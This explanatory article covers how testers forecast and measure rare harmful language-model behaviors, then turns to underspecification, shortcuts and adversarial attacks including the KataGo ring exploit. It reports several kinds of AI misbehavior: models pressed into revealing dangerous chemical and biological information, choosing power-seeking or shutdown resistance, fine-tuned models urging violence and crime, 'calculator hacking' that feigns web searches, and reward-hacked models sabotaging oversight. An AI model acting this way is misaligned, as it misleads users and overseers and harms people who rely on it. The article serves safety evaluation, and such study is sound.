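A test normally records only whether an answer was bad. Language models choose their words partly at random, however, so a query that draws a refusal today may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a specified bad behavior from a model. Two queries may both have drawn refusals even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion and the other 1 in 50. A simple count of failures would miss this warning sign.

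Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define the risk from a large number of queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, or roughly how well the best attack will work. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of *n* queries draws the behavior if users send each of them once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If all *n* queries had the same elicitation probability *p*, the aggregate risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to work. Jones and colleagues also forecast behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as one half.

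The forecast of worst-query risk works as follows:

1. The tester measures the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. The tester converts each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). A probability of 1 in a million has a score of about −2.6, 1 in 1,000 has −1.9, and one half has 0.4.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of all queries score at least that high. On a graph of the logarithm of that share against the score, the ten points should lie close to a straight line, and the tester fits one.
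4. The tester extends the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, reads off the score and converts it back to a probability.

If the line is log(share) = *a* × score + *b*, the forecast score for *n* queries is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

For example, suppose that the top 1 in 100 queries score at least −2 and the top 1 in 1,000 score at least −1.5. Those scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06 percent and 1.1 percent. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by half a point, so the highest-scoring of 100,000 queries should score about −0.5, a probability of 19 percent. A tester who has seen no query with more than a 1.1 percent chance of causing harm should therefore expect that, over 100,000 queries, some user will find one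 with a chance of about 19 percent.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that forms a straight line on this kind of graph. Jones and colleagues suggest why their scores might follow it, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy doesn't prove that the scores do, so the method has to be judged by how well it predicts.

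### How good the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each query tried to get a model to reveal the answer. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the answer, which they could calculate without generating thousands of responses. They repeatedly drew a small test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent use after release. They then used the small set to forecast the highest risk from any single query in the large set, and compared the forecast with the true value. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of both before safety training.

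Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set without accounting for how the highest scores behave differently. The table converts their reported average errors from powers of ten into factors.

| What they forecast | Typical error, straight-line method | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 230 |
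| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power or resisting shutdown.

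For dangerous information, the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. The method is clearly better than the baseline, but its typical error, a factor of 50, is large. If that error was calculated over the same forecasts as the share within a factor of ten, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

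A single fixed sentence is also a crude measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts had much smaller errors in this experiment, and 75 percent of the time they correctly predicted when some query would work more often than not.

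The method works only for a behavior that someone has specified, because nobody can measure the probability of an answer that nobody has thought to look for. It can help with a failure that the developer considers too rare to matter, but not with one that nobody anticipated. The test queries must also resemble those the model receives after release. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, though they mention attackers who adapt to the model as one likely cause of a difference. They also did not test any forecast over more than a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from 100,000 tests to a billion requests is a ten-thousandfold increase.

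Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on toxic prompts written by real people, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

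They trace such errors partly to a gap in the test set. A dangerous kind of request may be common enough to appear among a billion requests but too rare to appear among 100,000 tests, in which case the line describes only the other kinds. If the assistant that fails once in 10 million requests does so on ordinary requests that each carry a tiny risk, repeated sampling of a test set may reveal the problem, but if its failures all come from one odd type of request that fails every time, a test set without that type may contain no trace of it.

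Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster could recover information missing from the test queries, and they propose training the model until its worst scores fall on the line used for forecasting. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Developers still have to choose in advance which risk to measure.

### Better estimates and more realistic tests

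Other work from 2026 examines the effort needed to measure small probabilities. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid having to sample every query 10,000 times. They altered the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples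 than sampling the original model directly, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one query may be far off for a similar one.

Better measurements like these could also improve the forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its method's estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasting procedure.

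In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that automated red teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make a model fail, finds failures but does not measure how common they are. Their method estimates the chance of a rare failure in steps, without access to the model's internals. If 1 prompt in 10 produces an unusually long answer, and 1 in 10 of those produces a much longer one, the chance of the much longer answer is 1 in 100. More steps give estimates for rarer failures, with a few hundred queries in total. Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce runaway answers that waste computing time. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and a different distribution gave very different results, so they offer their figures as a way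 to compare models and not as estimates of how often customers will see the problem.

To predict before release how a model will behave in use, a developer needs the requests that customers send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had access to such requests for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) because they work at OpenAI. They took people's conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, deleted everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI now uses such simulations alongside its other checks before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

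For disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time. The simulations' predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the simulations did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to remove.

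These simulations can also find some failures that nobody has named, because an automated audit checks the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of conversations, and they found none. That threshold equals the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean tests. A failure that happened 100 times in a billion daily requests would be far below it and could go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it is about 10 percent.

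Some models now recognize tests and may behave differently in them, which weakens any inference from test results to behavior in use.

### Release as a larger test

A developer who cannot run enough tests can use customers' requests as further tests. In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small share of users first and widens access if no problem appears. Even a small share can reveal very rare failures. One percent of a billion daily requests is 10 million a day, or 70 million in a week. A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests would occur about seven times in that week, and the chance of it not occurring at all is less than 1 in 1,000. A full release would have produced about 700 occurrences in the same week.

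The company learns from the failures only if it recognizes them. Suppose each of the seven has a 10 percent chance of reaching someone at the company who sees that it is serious. The chance that at least one reaches such a person is then about 50 percent. The chance that two or more do, which is probably what it would take for somebody to suspect a pattern, is about 16 percent. Companies may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI did this with a 2025 update to GPT-4o that pleased users in a small trial, and soon withdrew the update because it was excessively flattering.

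OpenAI has argued for years for gradual release, which it calls "iterative deployment". It argues that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a model, so real use is necessary for learning about safety, and that it is better to learn while models are still limited and mistakes are small. The statistics support a good part of this. Staged release provides a sample of real requests hundreds of times larger than the tests in the example, and it does a small fraction of the harm that releasing to everyone at once would do. It also improves later tests, since Williams and colleagues could not have run their simulations without conversations from earlier releases. They found that even public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave useful, though less accurate, predictions.

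Waiting for failures to appear in use puts the risk on users. The seven dangerous answers go to seven people, who may not know that they are part of a trial and may gain nothing from it. This is easier to defend when the failure is a wrong restaurant address than when it is a wrong drug dose. Jones and colleagues note that for some high-stakes risks, even one occurrence is too many. In those cases, waiting for the failure to happen allows the very harm that the plan was meant to prevent.

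Even a careful staged release will miss some failures. A failure that occurs once in a billion requests has only a 7 percent chance of appearing in the trial week, yet after full release it would happen about once a day. Other failures occur during the trial but cause harm later. For example, an assistant may write a program with a security hole that the customer discovers a year after the trial ends. The trial's users may also be unrepresentative if the company starts with its own staff or with volunteers in one country.

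Deliberate attacks are even harder to catch because they have no fixed rate. An attacker who knows a sentence that defeats the assistant's safeguards can wait to use it until everyone has access. The failure then never occurs in the 70 million trial requests, but anyone who knows the sentence can trigger it repeatedly after release. The rule of three applies only if requests after release come from the same source as the tests, and attackers have a strong incentive to choose different ones.

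## Training experiments: why good test scores hide bad behavior

The inputs a system receives after release can differ from its tests even when nobody is attacking it. Developers usually collect one large set of examples, set some aside at random for testing, and train the model on the rest. A high score on the test examples is evidence that the model has learned something general about the collection and hasn't just memorized the training examples. But two models can learn different rules from the same collection and still get the same score.

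Suppose a fruit packer trains a camera system to separate ripe strawberries from unripe ones, using photographs in which ripe berries are nearly always on a blue tray and unripe ones on a white tray. One model might learn to use the color of the berry, and another the color of the tray. If 1 photograph in 10,000 shows a berry on the wrong tray, the models' scores on 10,000 test photographs will differ by about one photograph. Testing on a million photographs from the same collection would measure the gap more precisely, but the gap would still be 0.01 percentage points, which few people would take as a warning. If the packer then switches to white trays only, the second model will call every berry unripe.

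### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that have nearly the same error on held-out data. The trouble starts when those models behave differently elsewhere. Let P be the source of the training and test data, Q the conditions of use, and *E* the error rate. For two such models *f* and *g*,

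*E*(*f*, P) ≈ *E*(*g*, P), while *E*(*f*, Q) is far from *E*(*g*, Q)

Developers who compare models by their error on P have no basis for choosing between *f* and *g*, so they release one or the other by chance.

A simple epidemic forecast shows how large a difference a tie can hide. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, an infected person infects *β* others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Infections then grow at a daily rate of

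*β* − 1/*D*

Early case counts reveal this rate but not *β* and *D* separately. If *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10 days, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2 days, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. The share of people infected at the peak, however, is

1 − (1 + ln(*βD*))/(*βD*)

which is about 30 percent in the first version and under 5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for *D*, an arbitrary choice, influenced which forecast the procedure returned. Epidemiologists can settle the matter with outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious. A neural network has millions of parameters, and nobody knows which outside facts would pin them down.

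To see whether real networks have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights, among other things. On the ordinary test set, the 50 models averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst models would be about half a point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which models would do better on pixelated photographs.

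All 50 models did worse on pixelated images, which is a familiar effect of distribution shift. Their scores also varied more. This variation is the evidence of underspecification, because the models had the same design and data.

A medical model gave a similar result, though the evidence is thinner. The model looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It is meant to help clinics with few doctors, so it has to work with many kinds of camera. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. They compared the versions on 3,712 images from the standard test set and on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the versions on the new camera's images, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1 percent of the time. Two versions whose risk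 estimates were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar camera types differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could receive either version, because the standard test would not distinguish them.

Their test of a skin-condition model is less convincing. Accuracy varied more than expected for one of the four skin types they checked, with a *p*-value of 0.03. Four such checks would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11 percent of the time.

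Developers can also look for problems by retraining a model and comparing the different versions' answers. Pairs of the ResNet-50 models disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary test photographs, and on 51 percent of photographs that showed the same kinds of objects in unusual positions and settings. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer could also do it with inputs that arrive after release. However, this method can't detect a wrong rule that all the models have learned.

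### Shortcuts that raise the score

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the color of the strawberry tray. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that many models can do well on data like their training data, but only some solve the problem the way their developers intended. Seemingly arbitrary parts of the training procedure can make some solutions easier to reach than others.

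D'Amour and colleagues describe a case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. Suppose a collection has 100 cancers, of which doctors marked 90, and 900 harmless lesions, of which they marked 10. A model that detects only ink classifies 90 cancers and 890 harmless lesions correctly, a score of 98 percent. Suppose a clinic uses this model on photographs that nurses take before a doctor sees the patient. The photographs show no ink, so the model labels every lesion harmless and misses every cancer. If a tenth of the lesions are cancerous, it is still right 90 percent of the time.

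This differs from underspecification because the shortcut improves the test score. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so even an excellent model that looks only at the lesion could score lower than one that also uses the ink. Retraining with new seeds would probably produce the same flaw each time. To find the flaw, somebody has to notice the ink or test the model on photographs without it.

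Language models also take shortcuts, and the seed can affect how heavily they rely on them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgments agreed closely with people's, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated the test for many professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. An employer who used such a model to match applicants with job descriptions could therefore get noticeably more or less biased results from the same training procedure.

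### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In a later stage called fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it does a particular task. Companies that fine-tune an existing model expect the rest of its behavior to stay much the same.

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that this expectation can fail badly. Their paper appeared in Nature in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues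 discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on held-out programming requests would not have seen it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, repeated the experiment with a control for each condition. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 other prompts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance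 advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for companies that rely on people to review their training data, because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's o3-mini when Wang and colleagues only rewarded it for producing wrong answers, without giving it any to copy.

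How much a model's behavior worsens depends heavily on the model and the data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse. If *r*₀ is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*₁ the rate afterward, the change is

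(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₀)

A model that goes from 20 percent bad answers to 60 percent has a change of 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Some of Ministral's change may be general damage, since it also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues had a matching set with the same prompts but good answers, and training on those sets had almost no effect.

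Most other studies of emergent misalignment use a small set of questions and report one overall rate. On the eight most common questions, the insecure-code dataset produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models, so Betley and colleagues' result with GPT-4o doesn't necessarily hold for other models and training settings. But the longer test found a change of 0.18 in discrimination after the same training. Domingues and colleagues found that the eight questions measure the overall amount of misbehavior fairly well but miss much of its character. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. The ResNet-50 models also behaved differently despite equal scores, but the fine-tuned models' scores came from a test designed to find bad behavior.

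### Disputed causes and partial remedies

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a tool that breaks the activity into about 2.1 million patterns, and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehavior. The most effective one represents what they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model misbehaved, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, the misbehavior subsided. According to this explanation, the model already has representations of bad characters from the text it learned from, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them.

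Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in models that had behaved well. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

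Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training examples drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. This overstates the correlation because they chose the layer of each network where it was strongest, but the pattern held across many layers. A model that they had only told to play a villain showed no such pattern. When they changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average.

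These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. The steering experiments show that certain features can produce the behavior, while Li and colleagues show that fine-tuning affects some requests far more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and they could partly predict it from the model's activity before fine-tuning. A developer might use such predictions to choose which requests to test, but like Jones and colleagues' forecasts, they cover only a kind of harm chosen in advance.

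Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules to find a model that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Some ResNet-50 seeds produced a more robust model by chance, but a company that fine-tunes on bad data probably can't rely on getting such a seed.

The evidence on remedies is mixed. Wang and colleagues reported that further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Domingues and colleagues conclude from other work that remedies applied during training reduce the problem without removing it. Some interventions only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular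 trigger appears in the context. This is arguably worse than an obvious failure, because the developer can cite a good test result.

### Right once and right every time

The randomness that lets a refused query succeed on a later attempt can also make a language model answer an easy question wrongly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, made up of an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

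The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. All five scored 100 percent when a single success was enough, so they could answer the questions but didn't do so reliably.

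Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

Another model might always fail on the same 3 questions in every 100 and get the other 97 right. It would also score 97 percent on a single try, and it would still score 97 percent if it had to be right four times in a row. Users could learn to avoid the questions the second model gets wrong, but they couldn't be sure the first model would handle a task correctly just because it had done so before.

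Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. The 86 percent is therefore not an estimate of how these models do on easy questions in general. The result is better evidence that the strongest models are still inconsistent than of how often customers run into the inconsistency.

### Larger models and broader data

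D'Amour and colleagues tested whether larger models and more varied training data would eliminate these problems. They used 30 versions of BiT, a larger image model first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between versions in parentheses.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
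| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Unusual positions and settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The larger model made far fewer errors on every test. Its spread between versions was smaller for pixelated images, but more than twice as large for low contrast and for unusual positions. The comparison probably understates BiT's spread, because all 30 versions started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in fine-tuning. These are old models, and repeating the experiment by retraining one of today's leading language models 50 times would be extremely expensive.

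*Humanity's First Exam* tests current models on easy questions that models from a few months earlier got wrong. The best current models rarely fail one of these questions on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, so perceptual failures may need a different remedy.

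Size did not clearly protect models against emergent misalignment. Llama-3.3-70B changed more than Gemma-3-4B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study changed least, but the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left part of the network untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, changed little on average but by 0.425 in deception. Broader training data may even contribute to the problem, if Vetter and colleagues are right that the features behind it come from ordinary stories about villains.

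### From the laboratory to products

Researchers can retrain a model with one thing changed and measure the effect, so these experiments are good evidence about causes. But the researchers also choose the training data and test inputs, which makes the results poor evidence of how often products fail. For example, D'Amour and colleagues used the most severe pixelation in their benchmark, and few customers of a photo app will send images that pixelated.

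The main experiments on emergent misalignment used datasets made up of bad answers, whereas a company's own data would more likely contain some bad answers among many good ones. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of such mixtures depends on the share of wrong answers. With data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat for a higher score on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but deception and sabotage of oversight increased. A company with ordinary, messy data should therefore expect a weaker effect than the most dramatic examples suggest, but it has no good reason to assume there is none.

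D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behavior that a product needs, such as accuracy with every camera a clinic might own. They also found signs that developers can often get the desired behavior without lowering the ordinary test score. Such tests cover only the requirements that somebody has thought of. To learn how often a model fails in practice, someone has to compare its answers with what happened to the people who relied on them, as researchers did with a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis.

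## Adversarial experiments on systems thought to be reliable

Developers and outsiders can search for a model's failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample of inputs. They can change an input slightly, check whether the change moved the model closer to a mistake, and repeat. For more than a decade, researchers have run such searches on models with excellent test scores and have usually found failures.

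### Small changes that add up

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues tested image-recognition networks that did well on held-out photographs. When they altered the photographs so slightly that people could not see the change, the networks gave wrong answers. The researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

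score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker who may change each input by at most *ε* can lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score a little, and the total reduction is

*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

which grows with the number of inputs.

Suppose a photograph consists of 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and every weight in the model has a size of 0.01. The model gives the photograph a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95 percent probability that it shows a cat. The attacker changes each value by 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but all 150,000 together lower it by 6, to −3, and the probability of a cat falls to 5 percent.

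Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.00004 × √150,000, or 0.015, which is too little to notice. A tester who checked the model with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over small distances, so the same addition works on them. The argument also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training photographs. If two models learn similar weights for the same task, a change that lowers one model's score will tend to lower the other's. An attacker can therefore prepare the pictures on their own model and use them against someone else's.

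Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They proposed that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse, such as faint textures people don't notice. To test this, they altered photographs of dogs, for example, until a network classified them as cats, labeled them as cats, and trained a new network only on pictures made this way. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network recognized unaltered photographs far more often than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about cats. Training for accuracy favors such patterns because they raise the test score. The explanation probably doesn't cover every case, since Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial examples that contained no useful patterns and did not fool other networks.

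The most common defense is adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data. It helps, but it takes a lot of computation and gives only partial protection. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, compared with close to 100 percent on unaltered images. Sinha and colleagues still saw little progress in 2025.

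Image classifiers are not much better than people at recognizing pictures, and on many tasks they are worse. Their fragility may be a sign of immaturity that will disappear in systems that are very good at what they do. The Go program KataGo is a good test of this possibility.

### A Go program far better than any human

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

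David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and amateurs and professionals have used it since to practice and analyze their games. Its neural network suggests moves for a given position and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then tries possible continuations. The program's strength depends largely on how many it examines for each move, measured in "visits". KataGo learns by playing against itself. Since November 2020, volunteers' computers have contributed more than 95 million training games, according to KataGo's website.

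In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, but experts had still expected him to lose, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, targeted KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Image classifiers are rarely trained against an adversary, but a Go program that learns from self-play faces an opponent in every game. Self-play should therefore expose any obvious weakness, and further training should remove it.

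### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, with a method similar to KataGo's own, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it submit any position to that network but gave it no access to the weights.

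The adversary first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo, because a program that starts with random moves would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn very little. Once the adversary won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

Training the first adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. These wins depended on a scoring convention for computer Go. Human players would normally have removed the adversary's hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would have won.

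Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when the researchers repeated the adversary's training against that program, using about 14 percent as much computation as had been used to train KataGo, they found a much more serious flaw.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

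More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Only 50 games were played, so the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 percent. Even the low end is remarkable, because a search that deep takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

### Why a weak player can use it

The adversary loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. It can still beat KataGo because KataGo does not defend a group that it evaluates as safe. An opponent who knows about the ring doesn't need to outplay KataGo elsewhere on the board.

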